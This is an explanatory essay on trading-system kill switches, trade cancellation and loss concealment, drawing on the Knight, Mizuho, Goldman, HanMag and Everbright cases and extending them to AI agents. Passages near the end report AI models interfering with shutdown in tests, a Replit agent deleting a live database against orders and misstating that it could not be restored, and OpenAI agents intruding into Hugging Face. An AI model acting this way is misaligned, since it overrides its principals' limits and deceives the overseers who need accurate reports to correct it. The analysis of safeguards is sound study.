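Six weeks after the fault, Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, expressed reservations about kill switches at a conference. He argued that a switch should not shut down a whole firm because of a problem in one trading area, and said there were things to consider "before you just hit the big red button", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012).

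He had a point about firm-wide switches, but it doesn't explain why Knight's router kept running. The router handled only a small part of Knight's trading, so most of the business could probably have continued without it. The exchanges' proposal also allowed for this, since a firm could have separate limits on different connections to an exchange.

A badly timed stop can leave a firm exposed to losses. Suppose a market maker has just bought $100 million of shares and is about to sell $100 million of futures to protect itself if the market falls. If a kill switch blocks the second trade, every 1 percent fall in the market costs the firm $1 million. When many firms stop at once, as in the Flash Crash, the market also loses their buying and selling. Industry experts were warning by October 2013 that the push for kill switches could backfire, according to *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk,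 expert warns*.

The usual remedy is to let through orders that reduce a position and block those that increase it. In the example, the market maker could still sell its shares. This only works if the system checking the orders has an accurate record of the firm's position, which Knight's router was no longer tracking. The check therefore has to run in a separate system with its own records. The Industry Working Group similarly urged firms to compare their internal figures with the exchanges' copies of their trades.

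### False alarms

Flanagan also reported doubts that an exchange could distinguish a runaway program from one that had a lot of orders to send. Exchanges often can't, and the consequences of a mistake determine how strict a limit can be.

In this invented example, each wrongful shutdown costs a firm $5 million. A tight limit causes two a year, and a loose limit causes one every ten years. The firm has a genuine fault every five years, and the loose limit adds $30 million to the loss from each fault. The tight limit costs $10 million a year in false alarms. The loose limit costs $0.5 million a year in false alarms and $6 million a year in extra losses, so a sensible firm would choose the loose one.

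If the firm can switch off only the affected program, at a cost of $0.5 million each time, the tight limit costs $1 million a year and the loose one about $6 million, so the firm should choose the tight one. Fear of false alarms is therefore a better reason to build switches that stop only the affected program than to set high limits.

People in the industry mostly wanted more safeguards around the switch. *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, the trade association SIFMA's summary of an October 2012 SEC meeting, reports that participants agreed on the idea of kill switches but not on how to build them. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be best. The panelists accepted that simplicity mattered but wanted several layers and thresholds, and time for explanation before a switch was triggered.

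Knight had too much time to look for an explanation before its trading stopped. If all of its trading had gone through one exchange with a $100 million limit and an alert at 80 percent, the alert would have come after about 32 seconds at the average pace. The shutdown would have followed about 8 seconds later, too soon for anyone to explain the trading. A firm trading that heavily on purpose would have been cut off just as quickly, but it could have explained itself afterwards and resumed. That interruption would have cost far less than letting a fault run for another ten minutes.

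Simon Garland of the database company Kx Systems raised a further objection, telling Flanagan's publication that trading programs moved too fast for any monitoring to judge whether their orders were sensible. This is a problem for controls that check trades after they happen. A pre-trade limit avoids it because the order has to wait for the check. Firms dislike the wait because a slower order may miss its price, but a check at the exchange delays every firm equally, so it gives no firm a reason to skip it.

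### When an approaching halt speeds up selling

Circuit breakers can backfire because everyone can anticipate them, which is mostly not true of limits inside a single firm. An investor who expects trading to stop when the market has fallen 5 percent may rush to sell at 4 percent to avoid being stuck. If enough investors do this, the breaker helps cause the fall that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

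*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by the economist Hui Chen and his co-authors, presents a theoretical model in which investors who disagree about a share's value trade with one another, knowing that trading will halt if the price reaches a threshold. As the price nears the threshold, it becomes more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without a circuit breaker.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved by 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of the rule. On 7 January it reached 5 percent within a quarter of an hour of opening, then 7 percent within a minute or two after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

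Chinese shares might have fallen sharply anyway, since investors were worried about the currency and the economy. But the speed of the second fall suggests a rush to sell, and the small gap between the two thresholds probably made it worse, because investors knew after the pause that a further 2 percent fall would lock them in until the next day. American thresholds are 7, 13 and 20 percent. In March 2020 the American market reached 7 percent on four days, paused for 15 minutes each time, and never reached 13. This is more favorable evidence for circuit breakers, although four pauses are a small sample and the two markets differed in other ways.

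The magnet effect has little bearing on Knight. Other traders could not see its internal limits, and a faulty router does not send orders faster as a limit approaches.

### The order that Mizuho could not cancel

A kill switch can also fail. On 8 December 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo meant to sell one share of J-Com, a recruitment company on its first day of trading, for ¥610,000. The trader instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. J-Com had only about 14,500 shares, so the order was for about 42 times as many shares as existed.

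Mizuho's staff realised the mistake within a couple of minutes and sent commands to cancel the order. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's computer rejected them because of a software fault that appeared only in the unusual conditions this order had created. Mizuho telephoned the exchange, which would not cancel the order. The firm then started buying J-Com shares to use up its own order before others did. It lost about ¥40 billion, or roughly $340 million at the time.

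This case is nearly the opposite of Knight's. Mizuho noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do in about the time Knight's staff spent on their first look at the monitor. Nearly all of the remaining delay came in the last stage of stopping, when the command should have taken effect.

One automatic limit did work. The exchange set a lowest permitted price for each stock every day, so its system treated Mizuho's ¥1 order as an order at ¥572,000. Without this limit, Mizuho could have sold shares for far less. The exchange could also have halted trading in J-Com, and a Tokyo court later ordered it to pay Mizuho about ¥10.7 billion, largely for failing to do so.

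A cancel command is only a request to another computer, which may be handling the same strange situation that made the command necessary. MacSweeney reports in *It's Time to Get Serious About Software Testing, Says SEC Roundtable* that Anna Ewing, then Nasdaq's chief information officer, warned the 2012 roundtable against thinking of kill switches as "the big red easy button". A firm should test its switch with absurd orders as well as ordinary ones. It also needs a second way to stop that doesn't depend on the same software, such as cutting the connection.

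### Limits on AI trading agents

Systems that let AI agents trade now lack some of the safeguards that Knight lacked. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, October 2026) surveys 26 systems through which LLM agents can analyse or trade options. Eight were interfaces that brokers offer to agents, and most of the others were open-source projects. Seventeen of the 26 can carry out a trade with no mandatory human step, and 13 can incur a loss with no upper limit.

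An option is a right to buy or sell shares, usually 100 of them, at a fixed price until a set date. The seller of an option receives a payment and must honour the option if the buyer uses it. Suppose an agent sells the right to sell it 100 shares at $100 each and buys the right to sell 100 shares at $95 each, collecting a net $1 a share. If the shares become worthless, it has to buy them at $100 but can sell them at $95, so it loses $5 a share minus the $1, or $400 in total. If it had sold only the first option for the same $1 a share, it would lose $99 a share, or $9,900. If it sells the right to *buy* shares that it doesn't own, its potential loss is unlimited because the share price can rise indefinitely.

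An order with protection and an order without it may both be for a single contract, so a cap on order size lets both through. Ten of the 22 systems that can place orders check each order against a limit that the AI model doesn't control, but only 4 calculate the largest possible loss and enforce a maximum before placing the order. Four of the 13 systems with unbounded losses cap order size, which is the wrong quantity to limit, as price was in Knight's case.

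Some of these safeguards resemble the $2 million limit that was not connected to anything. The broker Webull's interface includes code to control the size of orders, but neither of the functions that check options orders uses it. Tastytrade, another broker, requires a trial run before each order, but the agent that requests the trial run can also approve the result. In many open-source systems, the safeguard is an instruction in the model's prompt or a setting that the user may leave off. An instruction may catch an accidental error, but it gives little protection against someone who plants misleading text in the news the agent reads, because that text reaches the model in the same way as the instruction.

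Only 5 of the 22 systems combine monitoring with a kill switch outside the model. Human approval doesn't make up for this, because only 3 of the 26 require it for every order in every configuration. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation make customers approve each order their agents draft, but unlimited losses are still possible at both, because an order that has lost its protective option looks to the customer like a routine trade that brings in money.

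The survey has some limitations. Wang and Saxena scored public documents and code, so a broker's private safeguards count as missing, and an LLM helped score half of the systems. They chose nine of the smaller projects for their variety, so the totals are not estimates for all trading agents. "Unbounded" also describes the worst outcome an order allows, and a broker would usually close a losing account long before that. This does not always happen in time. They cite a human-run fund that sold unprotected natural-gas options in 2018 and had to tell about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more.

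The best-protected systems show that better controls are feasible. In one, ordinary code rejects any trade that breaks its rules, and the LLM can only turn down trades the code has allowed, so it can't make the system less cautious. That project trades with pretend money and has no followers on the code-sharing site GitHub, while none of the brokers' interfaces fully implements more than three of the 18 safeguards.

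Wang and Saxena's earlier review of 15 academic designs for trading agents found that none of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the LLM to respond. The seven designs with published code also had no position limit outside the model, although none of that code could place real orders. A halt that has to pass through the model depends on the part that may be at fault, much as Mizuho's cancel command depended on the exchange's software. Unlike order routers, some AI models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests.

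### Stop buttons for other agents, and for markets

Outside trading, it is hard to find out whether AI agents have a reliable emergency stop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, web browsers and business tools. It records 45 pieces of information about each one, including whether it has an emergency stop. In the safety category, no public information was found for 135 of 240 entries.

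A blank entry in the index means "none found", a separate category from a confirmed "none", so the safeguard may still exist. An entry that lists a stop button shows only that the developer describes one, because Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and letters from developers and did not test the agents' behaviour. A documented control can still fail, as the Tokyo Stock Exchange's cancel command did. Only 4 of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when the researchers asked them to check their entries.

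A stop button on each agent might not help if thousands sold the same shares at once. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden described simulations that the Bank of England is running with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of AI agents make them act as a herd. She said this work "can also explore" whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* makes the idea sound closer to a policy than her words do. It also reports that a parliamentary committee criticised the Bank and the FCA in January for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI.

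Choosing the switch's trigger would be the hard part. A price threshold could produce a magnet effect, especially if the agents know where it is and respond to it in similar ways. It could also miss a crash, as the existing American pause did in all of Wang and Saxena's simulated fake-headline crashes. A switch that blocked only AI agents would let everyone else keep trading, but the exchange would first have to know which orders came from agents, and the switch would block their buying as well as their selling.

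## What stopping does not undo

Even an instant kill switch prevents only a system's future actions. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still owned or owed $6.65 billion of shares, and it took until the next day to close those positions. The loss from a fault therefore depends partly on what people can do about the actions a system has already taken.

An action is *reversible* if somebody can restore the situation that existed before it. Reversibility is a matter of degree, since restoring things may take time, cost money or only partly succeed. The online shop that sold $200 phones for $20 can stop further sales by closing its site. If it has sold 1,000 phones but shipped only 100, it can probably cancel the other 900 orders, leaving a loss of $18,000 on the shipped phones instead of $180,000 on all of them.

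If a fault loses money at a steady rate *R* for a time *T*, and somebody later reverses a fraction *r* of the loss, the firm is left with:

remaining loss = R × T × (1 − r)

Reversing half of the loss saves as much as stopping the fault in half the time, and reversing 90 percent saves as much as stopping it in a tenth of the time.

### Getting rid of Knight's positions

The orders stopped at about 10:15, but Knight could still have lost much more. If the shares it owned had fallen 5 percent and the shares it owed had risen 5 percent, it would have lost another $333 million without sending another order. Prices returned to normal within a day, so holding the positions might have reduced the loss, but nobody at Knight could have known that. The positions were more than four times the firm's equity, and under the settlement rules of the time it had three business days to pay for what it had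 bought and deliver what it had sold.

Knight chose to sell its accumulated shares quickly. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that the investment bank Goldman Sachs agreed to buy them at a discount, which freed up Knight's capital. The discount compensated Goldman for taking on the risk that prices would move against it.

Neither firm appears to have published the discount, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from the sale. Each percentage point of discount on the full $6.65 billion of positions would have cost Knight $66.5 million. Typical price moves would explain all but about $281 million of Knight's trading loss. A discount of about 4.2 percent would account for all of that remainder, but the actual discount was probably smaller, since other trading costs must account for part of it.

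### Why most of Knight's trades stood

An exchange can cancel a trade because it controls the record of what both sides agreed to. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, as City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported.

The exchange was following rules that regulators had tightened after the Flash Crash. In May 2010 the exchanges had cancelled only trades at least 60 percent away from the earlier price, and had no clear guidelines for choosing that figure. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations*, a notice on the later rules, cites reports that this added to investors' confusion on the day of the crash. The new rules set the thresholds in advance. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that when a stock's circuit breaker paused trading, exchanges would cancel trades at least 10, 5 or 3 percent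 beyond the price that triggered the pause, depending on the share price. For an error that affected 20 or more stocks at once, the threshold was 30 percent.

The threshold for cancelling trades can determine nearly all of the loss in a stock. Suppose a faulty router buys 100,000 shares and pushes the price from $20 to $24, with impact following the square-root law. It pays about $267,000 more than it would have at $20. A 30 percent threshold cancels nothing, because the price never reaches $26. A 10 percent threshold cancels every trade above $22, which is the last 75,000 shares, and the extra cost falls to about $33,000.

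A lower threshold would have helped Knight less than this example suggests. A 10 percent threshold might have covered several times as many stocks as the six, since 37 of the stocks Knight traded heavily moved by more than 10 percent. But Knight lost only about seven cents on the dollar overall, and many of its trades were at prices that looked ordinary. Its error was in how much it traded, which a rule based only on price does not address.

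Knight asked the SEC for an exemption, probably early in the week of the fault. Lincoln Daily News (2012) dates the request to the following weekend, but Knight had announced on the Thursday that it had already closed the positions, so the weekend is more likely when the request became public. The SEC refused, and its chairman, Mary Schapiro, said that October that "there was not a good reason to socialize the losses" from Knight's mistake.

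Knight had received better treatment ten years earlier. It's a Weird Weird Weird World (2012), a blog, quotes a Bloomberg report that Knight mistakenly sold a million of its own shares but suffered almost no consequences because officials agreed to void the trades. Cancelling trades in one stock is much less disruptive than cancelling them in 154, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. But the comparison shows that whether a stock trade can be undone depends on who has the authority and what rules they follow.

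### Goldman's options error

On 20 August 2013, a year after it helped Knight, Goldman Sachs had a similar accident. Its system for matching customers' options orders with Goldman's own offers was supposed to hold those offers internally until a matching customer order arrived. A configuration error turned them into live orders, all priced at $1, according to SEC (2015), the regulator's announcement of its case against the bank.

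Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to the options exchanges in less than an hour. It noticed the problem, stopped creating new orders and started cancelling the old ones before the market opened, as SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* describes. But it did not cancel them all in time, and within minutes of the opening, other traders had accepted orders for about 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares.

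Goldman's circuit breakers, which cut off outgoing orders when the rate of messages passed a set level, could have prevented much of this. They did trigger, but an employee in "Mission Control", the unit that monitored the trading systems, repeatedly lifted the blocks before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that nobody had told the unit that Goldman had switched to a new system the day before. The employee had no authorisation from the options traders, but The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that he believed he had the authority and that no one objected.

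The error could have cost Goldman as much as $500 million. It cost about $38 million because the exchanges cancelled many of the trades and adjusted the prices of others. Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013) reproduces a news report that the New York Stock Exchange's two options markets cancelled roughly 80 percent of the erroneous contracts. If $500 million is a fair estimate of the loss without the cancellations and adjustments, the exchanges reversed about 92 percent of it. Goldman would have had to stop the error in about one-thirteenth of the time to save as much, if the losses had built up at a steady rate.

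### HanMag's 143 seconds

Four months later, on 12 December 2013, HanMag Securities, a small South Korean broker, made an error that destroyed the firm. While setting up a program that traded options on the country's main share index, an employee entered the number of days remaining divided by zero instead of by 365. Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing* gives an example of the result. When the market opened, traders could sell one option at 32.5 points and buy it at 34.55. HanMag's program offered to sell it at 0.51 or buy it at 62.65.

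HanMag shut the system down 143 seconds after the first error, far quicker than Knight or Citigroup. By then it had lost 46.2 billion won, or roughly $44 million, against equity of about 20 billion won. It lost about $300,000 a second on average, nearly twice Knight's rate.

HanMag asked the Korea Exchange to hold back the payments that the trades required. The exchange refused and paid HanMag's counterparties the next day from a fund that all its member firms had paid into. In a Financial Times article carried by Euro2day as *South Korea exchange rushes to implement 'kill switch'*, an exchange official said that HanMag had applied to cancel only one order, whose loss of 550 million won was below the exchange's 1 billion won minimum for cancelling. The counterparties would also have had to agree. HanMag may have handled its request badly, but it was unlikely to recover much under a rule that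 required the consent of whoever had made the money.

Most of the counterparties returned their gains voluntarily, but one hedge fund kept about 36 billion won. That was 1.8 times HanMag's capital, so the loss would have exceeded the firm's capital even if everyone else had returned everything.

HanMag went bankrupt, and the state deposit insurer took over its lawsuit against the fund. Under Korean law, someone who makes an agreement by mistake through gross negligence can cancel it only if the other side knew of the mistake and exploited it. The insurer argued that the fund had placed about 100 orders at absurd prices to catch this kind of error. The courts disagreed, because the fund had submitted many of its orders before the market opened and traded the same way before and after that day. The case ended in April 2023, more than nine years after the 143-second trading error.

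### How much the cancellation rules explain

| | Knight, 2012 | Goldman Sachs, 2013 | HanMag, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main error in the orders | Quantity | Price | Price |
| Time the fault ran | About 45 minutes | Less than an hour, mostly before the opening | 143 seconds |
| What the exchange reversed | Trades in 6 of 154 stocks | Most of the trades | Nothing |
| Final loss | About $460 million | About $38 million | About $44 million |
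| Final loss as a share of equity | 31 percent | Under 0.1 percent | About 230 percent |

Goldman and HanMag are the clearest comparison, because both sent options orders at absurd prices. Goldman's potential loss was more than 11 times HanMag's, and its staff had overridden the control that should have stopped the orders. HanMag stopped in under two and a half minutes, but Goldman still lost less, and the obvious reason is the cancellation rules. If the Korea Exchange had reversed 92 percent of HanMag's loss, the firm would have lost about 3.5 billion won and probably survived.

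The same calculation for Knight gives a loss of about $35 million instead of $460 million, but it is less convincing. Goldman's $1 orders were often far from the market price, so a price-based rule could catch them. Most of Knight's trades would not have qualified under that rule. The size of the loss therefore depends on the type of error as well as the rule.

Goldman's size explains why it survived better than it explains how much it lost. The bank had more than $70 billion of equity, so even the full $500 million loss would have been less than 1 percent of it. Cancelling trades saved Goldman a lot of money, but for HanMag it might have kept the firm in business.

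A large bank might also get more favourable decisions. Two days after the error, the brokerage Themis Trading raised this suspicion in *Ripple! Goldman Algo vs. Knight Algo* (2013). It pointed out that exchanges earned over half of their revenue from derivatives such as options, and suggested that they had protected their most profitable business. Exchange officials had some discretion, since each options exchange had its own procedures and staff spent a day going through the trades. But the blog post offers no direct evidence of favouritism, and the SEC described the cancellations as following the exchanges' rules on clearly erroneous trades. Knight was not an outsider either, since it handled a large share of American trading.

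### The case against easy cancellation

Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, thought the rules were too strict. "If it was an error, you should be able to fix an error," he told the conference where he also discussed kill switches, according to the Los Angeles Times. But every trade has a counterparty, who has usually done nothing wrong.

Suppose a trader accepts one of Goldman's $1 offers to sell an option, which gives her the right to buy 100 shares. To protect herself against a fall in the share price, she sells 50 shares short at $50 each. That night the exchange cancels the option trade. The next morning the shares are at $52, and she loses $100 buying them back, with no gain on the option to offset the loss. She is worse off than if Goldman had never made the mistake. Adjusting the option's price would have left her protection intact and removed only the windfall, which is a good reason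 to prefer adjustments where the exchange can work out a fair price.

Making trades easy to cancel would also weaken firms' incentive to prevent errors. Suppose a firm expects a $460 million fault once every hundred years, an average loss of $4.6 million a year. A control that prevents it for $1 million a year is worth buying. But if exchanges reverse 92 percent of the loss, the firm's average loss falls to about $0.4 million a year, and the control costs the firm more than it saves. The firm's counterparties bear the rest of the loss. Regulators can restore some of the incentive with fines, but Goldman's $7 million penalty was small next to the $462 million it avoided losing.

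Uncertainty about whether trades will be cancelled gives people less reason to buy at low prices during a crash, when buyers are needed. They may think the exchange could cancel a purchase that turns out well but let it stand if it turns out badly. Fixed thresholds for cancellation reduce this problem. CMS's *SEC* (2012) quotes a statement Schapiro made after Knight's fault, in which she said that clear rules on which trades could be cancelled had given the market certainty.

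These are strong arguments against letting firms undo any trade they regret, but HanMag is a problem for Schapiro's point about socialising losses, because a firm can't pay more than it has. Bizhankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds* reports that when HanMag's bankruptcy closed more than a decade later, the Korea Exchange received 3.4 billion won of the 41.1 billion it claimed. The exchange had used the members' fund, so the other brokers had paid for most of HanMag's mistake while one hedge fund kept its profit. Letting the trades stand spread the loss more widely than cancelling them would have done.

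South Korea afterwards changed its rules so that, from September 2014, the exchange could correct or reject derivatives orders that were too far from the last price, according to New York Institute of Finance's *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures*. Yoon (2015) reported that the exchange planned to extend relief for large errors to share trading the next year. A high threshold for relief, based on both price and size, seems a reasonable compromise, because firms still pay for small errors but a typing mistake doesn't bankrupt them.

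### A transfer and a deletion by AI agents

Exchanges had decades to develop rules for undoing trades, but AI agents act in many settings that have no such rules. Two incidents show how much the setting affects whether an action can be undone.

On 22 February 2026 an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on the social network X, but sent everything it had, which it valued at about $250,000. Finder, a consumer finance website, reports that an OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". The $250,000 figure may overstate the loss, because most of the value must have come from gains in those few days and might have been hard to turn into cash.

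Switching the bot off a second later would not have recovered any of the owner's money. Cryptocurrencies usually run on a public blockchain, a record of transactions that many independent computers maintain, and no operator can reverse an entry on request. The sender has to ask the recipient for the money back, as HanMag did. In a rare exception in 2016, most users of the Ethereum blockchain agreed to rewrite its record after a theft of about $50 million, but this took a month of public argument, and some users refused and kept using the old record.

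In the other incident, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to change nothing without permission. Despite a message from the agent that the data could not be restored, Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that the company was separating test databases from live ones.

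The company's live database was deleted, but the data survived because another copy existed and the company could use it without anyone's consent. Without that backup, the deletion might have been more destructive than Lobstar Wilde's tip, which went to somebody who could keep the money. The Replit agent was also mistaken about the rollback, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's own judgment of whether an action can be undone.

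### Actions that nobody can cancel

| Action by an agent | Who can cancel it | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Trade on an exchange | The exchange, if the price was far enough from the market | Errors at ordinary prices |
| Card payment | The bank or card company, after a dispute | Delay, and a loss if the dispute fails |
| Deletion with a backup | The owner of the data | Work done since the last backup |
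| Deletion without a backup | Nobody | The full loss |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | Normally nobody | The full loss, unless the recipient returns the money |
| Sending confidential information to outsiders | Nobody | Whatever the recipients have read or copied |
| Physical damage or injury | Nobody | Repair or compensation at best |

No organisation can undo the last four actions the way a stock exchange can cancel a mistaken trade. A court can order someone to return money or pay compensation, but it can't make people forget a secret. Some of the other actions are harder to reverse than they look. An e-mail system may let a user recall a message, for instance, but that doesn't help once somebody has read it.

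Even on an exchange, cancelling trades would do little to fix the mistakes a trading agent is most likely to make. If a customer asks an agent to buy shares in one company and it buys shares in another with a similar name at the normal market price, no price threshold would catch the error. Finder compared the terms of five trading platforms that offer AI agents to ordinary customers, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The American insurance scheme for brokerage accounts covers missing assets when a broker fails, so it would not cover an unwanted purchase at a solvent broker.

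The customer can limit the loss beforehand. Robinhood makes customers put the agent's money in a separate account, so an agent given $500 of a customer's $50,000 can't spend the rest. Coinbase offers a similar arrangement, with caps on the size of each trade. Webull's disclosures describe no separate account, and its agents connect to the customer's main one.

Developers can also create a chance to cancel by delaying large transfers. With a one-day delay on transfers above $1,000, Lobstar Wilde could still have sent a small tip immediately, and its owner would have had a day to notice that it was about to give away everything else.

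## Loss without concealment

Delaying a large transfer by a day protects an agent's owner only if the pending transfer appears somewhere the owner will look. If the agent hid it, the money would still leave, a day later. Knight lost about $460 million on 1 August 2012 without any concealment by its staff or its router, as far as the SEC's order shows. A fault like Knight's could cost much more if it were also hidden.

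### Concealment and what resembles it

*Concealment* is action by the agent that causes a loss, or by its owner, to keep others from learning of the loss. A loss can continue for a long time without concealment. For example, the online shop whose pricing program sells $200 phones for $20 may keep losing money because the program sends warnings to an e-mail address that nobody checks, or because the manager sees sales jump and assumes that an advertisement is working. In both cases, nobody has tried to hide the loss from her. It would be concealment if the programmer who made the mistake edited the sales report to show the phones selling at $200.

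The definition depends on purpose, which is hard to establish for a program. One workable test is whether an action helps the task in any way besides keeping people uninformed. A program that deletes its logs whenever the disk is full may destroy the record of an error, but it would have deleted the logs even if there had been no error. Deleting only the entries that record errors has hardly any use except to stop people from finding the errors.

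The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The shop can send unread warnings to someone on duty, and a rule for stopping unexplained activity helps when people see a problem but don't understand it. Neither helps much against concealment, because the warning may never go out and the activity may look normal. The shop would then need a separate record that the programmer can't edit, such as the bank's list of payments.

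Nobody at Knight read the 97 e-mails naming Power Peg or understood the positions they could see filling the 33 Account. Some of the information in Knight's systems and documents was also false. According to the SEC, the router marked its short sales "long", as if Knight owned the shares. An early written description of Knight's controls, meant partly for regulators, omitted a group that produced much of the firm's trading. Knight didn't add the desk behind the $7.5 million loss of October 2011 until July 2012.

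All of this could mislead people, but nothing in the order suggests that anyone meant it to. The SEC concluded that Knight had "willfully" broken the rules. In securities law, that means only that the firm knew what it was doing, so the finding doesn't imply that Knight meant to deceive anyone or even knew it was breaking a rule.

### Loss rate and stopping time

Human rogue traders usually lose money over a much longer period. Nick Leeson, who traded in Singapore for the British bank Barings, hid his losses from 1992 until February 1995, when they passed £800 million and bankrupted the bank. He used an account meant for trading errors, much like Knight's 33 Account, but kept it out of the reports to London.

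Both kinds of loss fit a rough formula:

loss ≈ loss rate × stopping time

Speed raises the loss rate, and concealment lengthens the stopping time, mainly because people notice the losses later. The cases in the table are invented and assume a constant loss rate, a trading day of six and a half hours, and a firm with enough capital to keep trading.

| Type of loss | Loss rate | Stopping time | Total loss |
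|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and open | $10 million a minute | 45 minutes | $450 million |
| Slow and hidden | $1 million a trading day | 500 trading days, or about two years | $500 million |
| Fast and hidden | $10 million a minute | One trading day | $3.9 billion |

The fast open loss and the slow hidden one are about the same size, although the fast one grows about 3,900 times as fast. Hiding the fast loss for a day makes it almost nine times as large. Few firms could lose that much, so in practice a fast hidden loss may end when the money runs out. At $10 million a minute, Knight would have lost all its equity in about two and a half hours.

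The formula also treats speed and concealment as independent, which they aren't. A loss of $1 million a day can go unnoticed among a bank's ordinary gains and losses. Losing $10 million a minute in the stock market takes a huge amount of trading, which moves prices and attracts the attention of other firms, so fast hidden losses are probably rare there. They seem more likely where the damage doesn't move a price or appear on anyone else's screen, as when somebody copies confidential files.

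### Knight's router with one change

Suppose Knight's router had traded exactly as it did on 1 August, but had reported to the firm's risk monitor that its net position in every stock was zero.

If Knight's positions had been concealed, most of the morning's warnings would still have come. The New York Stock Exchange would still have called at about 9:35, because it was looking at orders and prices in its own market. Wizzard Software's shares would still have risen to four times their previous price. The unread e-mails would still have arrived, since they came before the opening and did not concern positions. But senior staff would not have seen positions building up in the 33 Account, which was their best evidence from inside the firm that the problem was Knight's.

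Seeing the account didn't help the firm's staff find the fault, but it did support what the exchange was telling them. If the monitor had been flat, they would have had a reason to think the exchange had the wrong firm.

Some invented probabilities show how much this could matter. Suppose the exchange's call makes staff 80 percent sure that Knight has a real fault, which is odds of 4 to 1. They believe the monitor shows flat positions in 95 percent of false alarms but in only 5 percent of real faults. When they see flat positions, the odds become 4 × 5/95, or about 0.21 to 1, and the probability of a real fault falls to 17 percent. That is slightly above the threshold of about 14 percent from the earlier example, so they should still disconnect the router. If they believe the figures are 98 and 2 percent instead, the probability drops below 8 percent. Waiting would then be sensible on the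 evidence they had, but it would lose a lot of money if the fault were real.

How much longer the router would have run depends on who stopped it. If the exchange cut Knight off, as the Wall Street Journal reported, it acted on information that the router could not alter, so a false report inside Knight would have made little difference on that exchange. Orders to other venues could have continued, losing about $600 million an hour if the average loss rate held. The deception could hardly have lasted beyond the day, because the exchanges and the clearing agencies kept their own records of Knight's trades. At the same rate, though, the loss would have reached about $4 billion by the close, far more than Knight had.

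The false report would also have defeated any automatic limit that relied on it. The router's own figures would have shown zero all morning, so a $2 million limit based on them would not have triggered. Basing the limit on the exchanges' records could still have stopped the router within seconds.

### Everbright's three hours of silence

People can conceal a machine's error after it has happened. At 11:05 a.m. on 16 August 2013, a trading system at Everbright Securities, a large Chinese broker, generated more than 26,000 unintended buy orders in about two seconds. The orders were worth about 23.4 billion yuan ($3.8 billion), and about 7.3 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) worth went through. Shanghai's main share index jumped more than 5 percent within minutes.

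All of the system's orders went openly to the exchange. Everbright's managers soon learned why prices had jumped, but most investors didn't know. During the lunch break, the managers decided to protect the firm before telling the public. When trading resumed at 1:00, Everbright sold index futures, a position that would gain if the market fell back, along with funds that held the kind of shares it had bought by mistake. It did not announce the error until 2:22, so anyone who bought from it at 1:30 had not been told that the morning's rise was an accident. The company's board secretary had also told a reporter that rumours of a mistaken order were false, apparently without checking.

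The China Securities Regulatory Commission treated the afternoon sales as insider trading. It calculated that Everbright had gained, or avoided losing, about 87 million yuan through them. It confiscated that sum and fined the firm five times as much, for a total of about 523 million yuan ($85 million). Everbright had estimated its loss from the error that day at about 194 million yuan, so the penalty for what its managers did afterwards was more than twice the estimated loss.

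One of the executives the regulator punished went to court and lost. He argued that selling futures was a normal way to reduce an unwanted position, and that a news site had already identified Everbright as the source of the orders. He was right that a firm with an unwanted position has to reduce its risk quickly, as Knight did when it sold its shares to Goldman Sachs. But Everbright could have published a short statement first. It would then have received worse prices for its futures, and the buyers would have known about the orders.

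Everbright's silence moved part of the loss onto other people. It did not make the fault last longer, because the erroneous orders had stopped well before lunch. The formula for loss rate and stopping time leaves out this shift because it measures only how much the fault costs.

### Two intrusions by AI agents

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into other organisations' computer systems several times. Two of these intrusions have published dates good enough to compare how long each went unnoticed.

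The better-known target was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main intrusion to 11 and 12 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received a security alert about its agents on 19 July and connected their activity to Hugging Face the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been. As at Knight, somebody outside the firm noticed the problem and acted on it, in this case before the firm knew about it.

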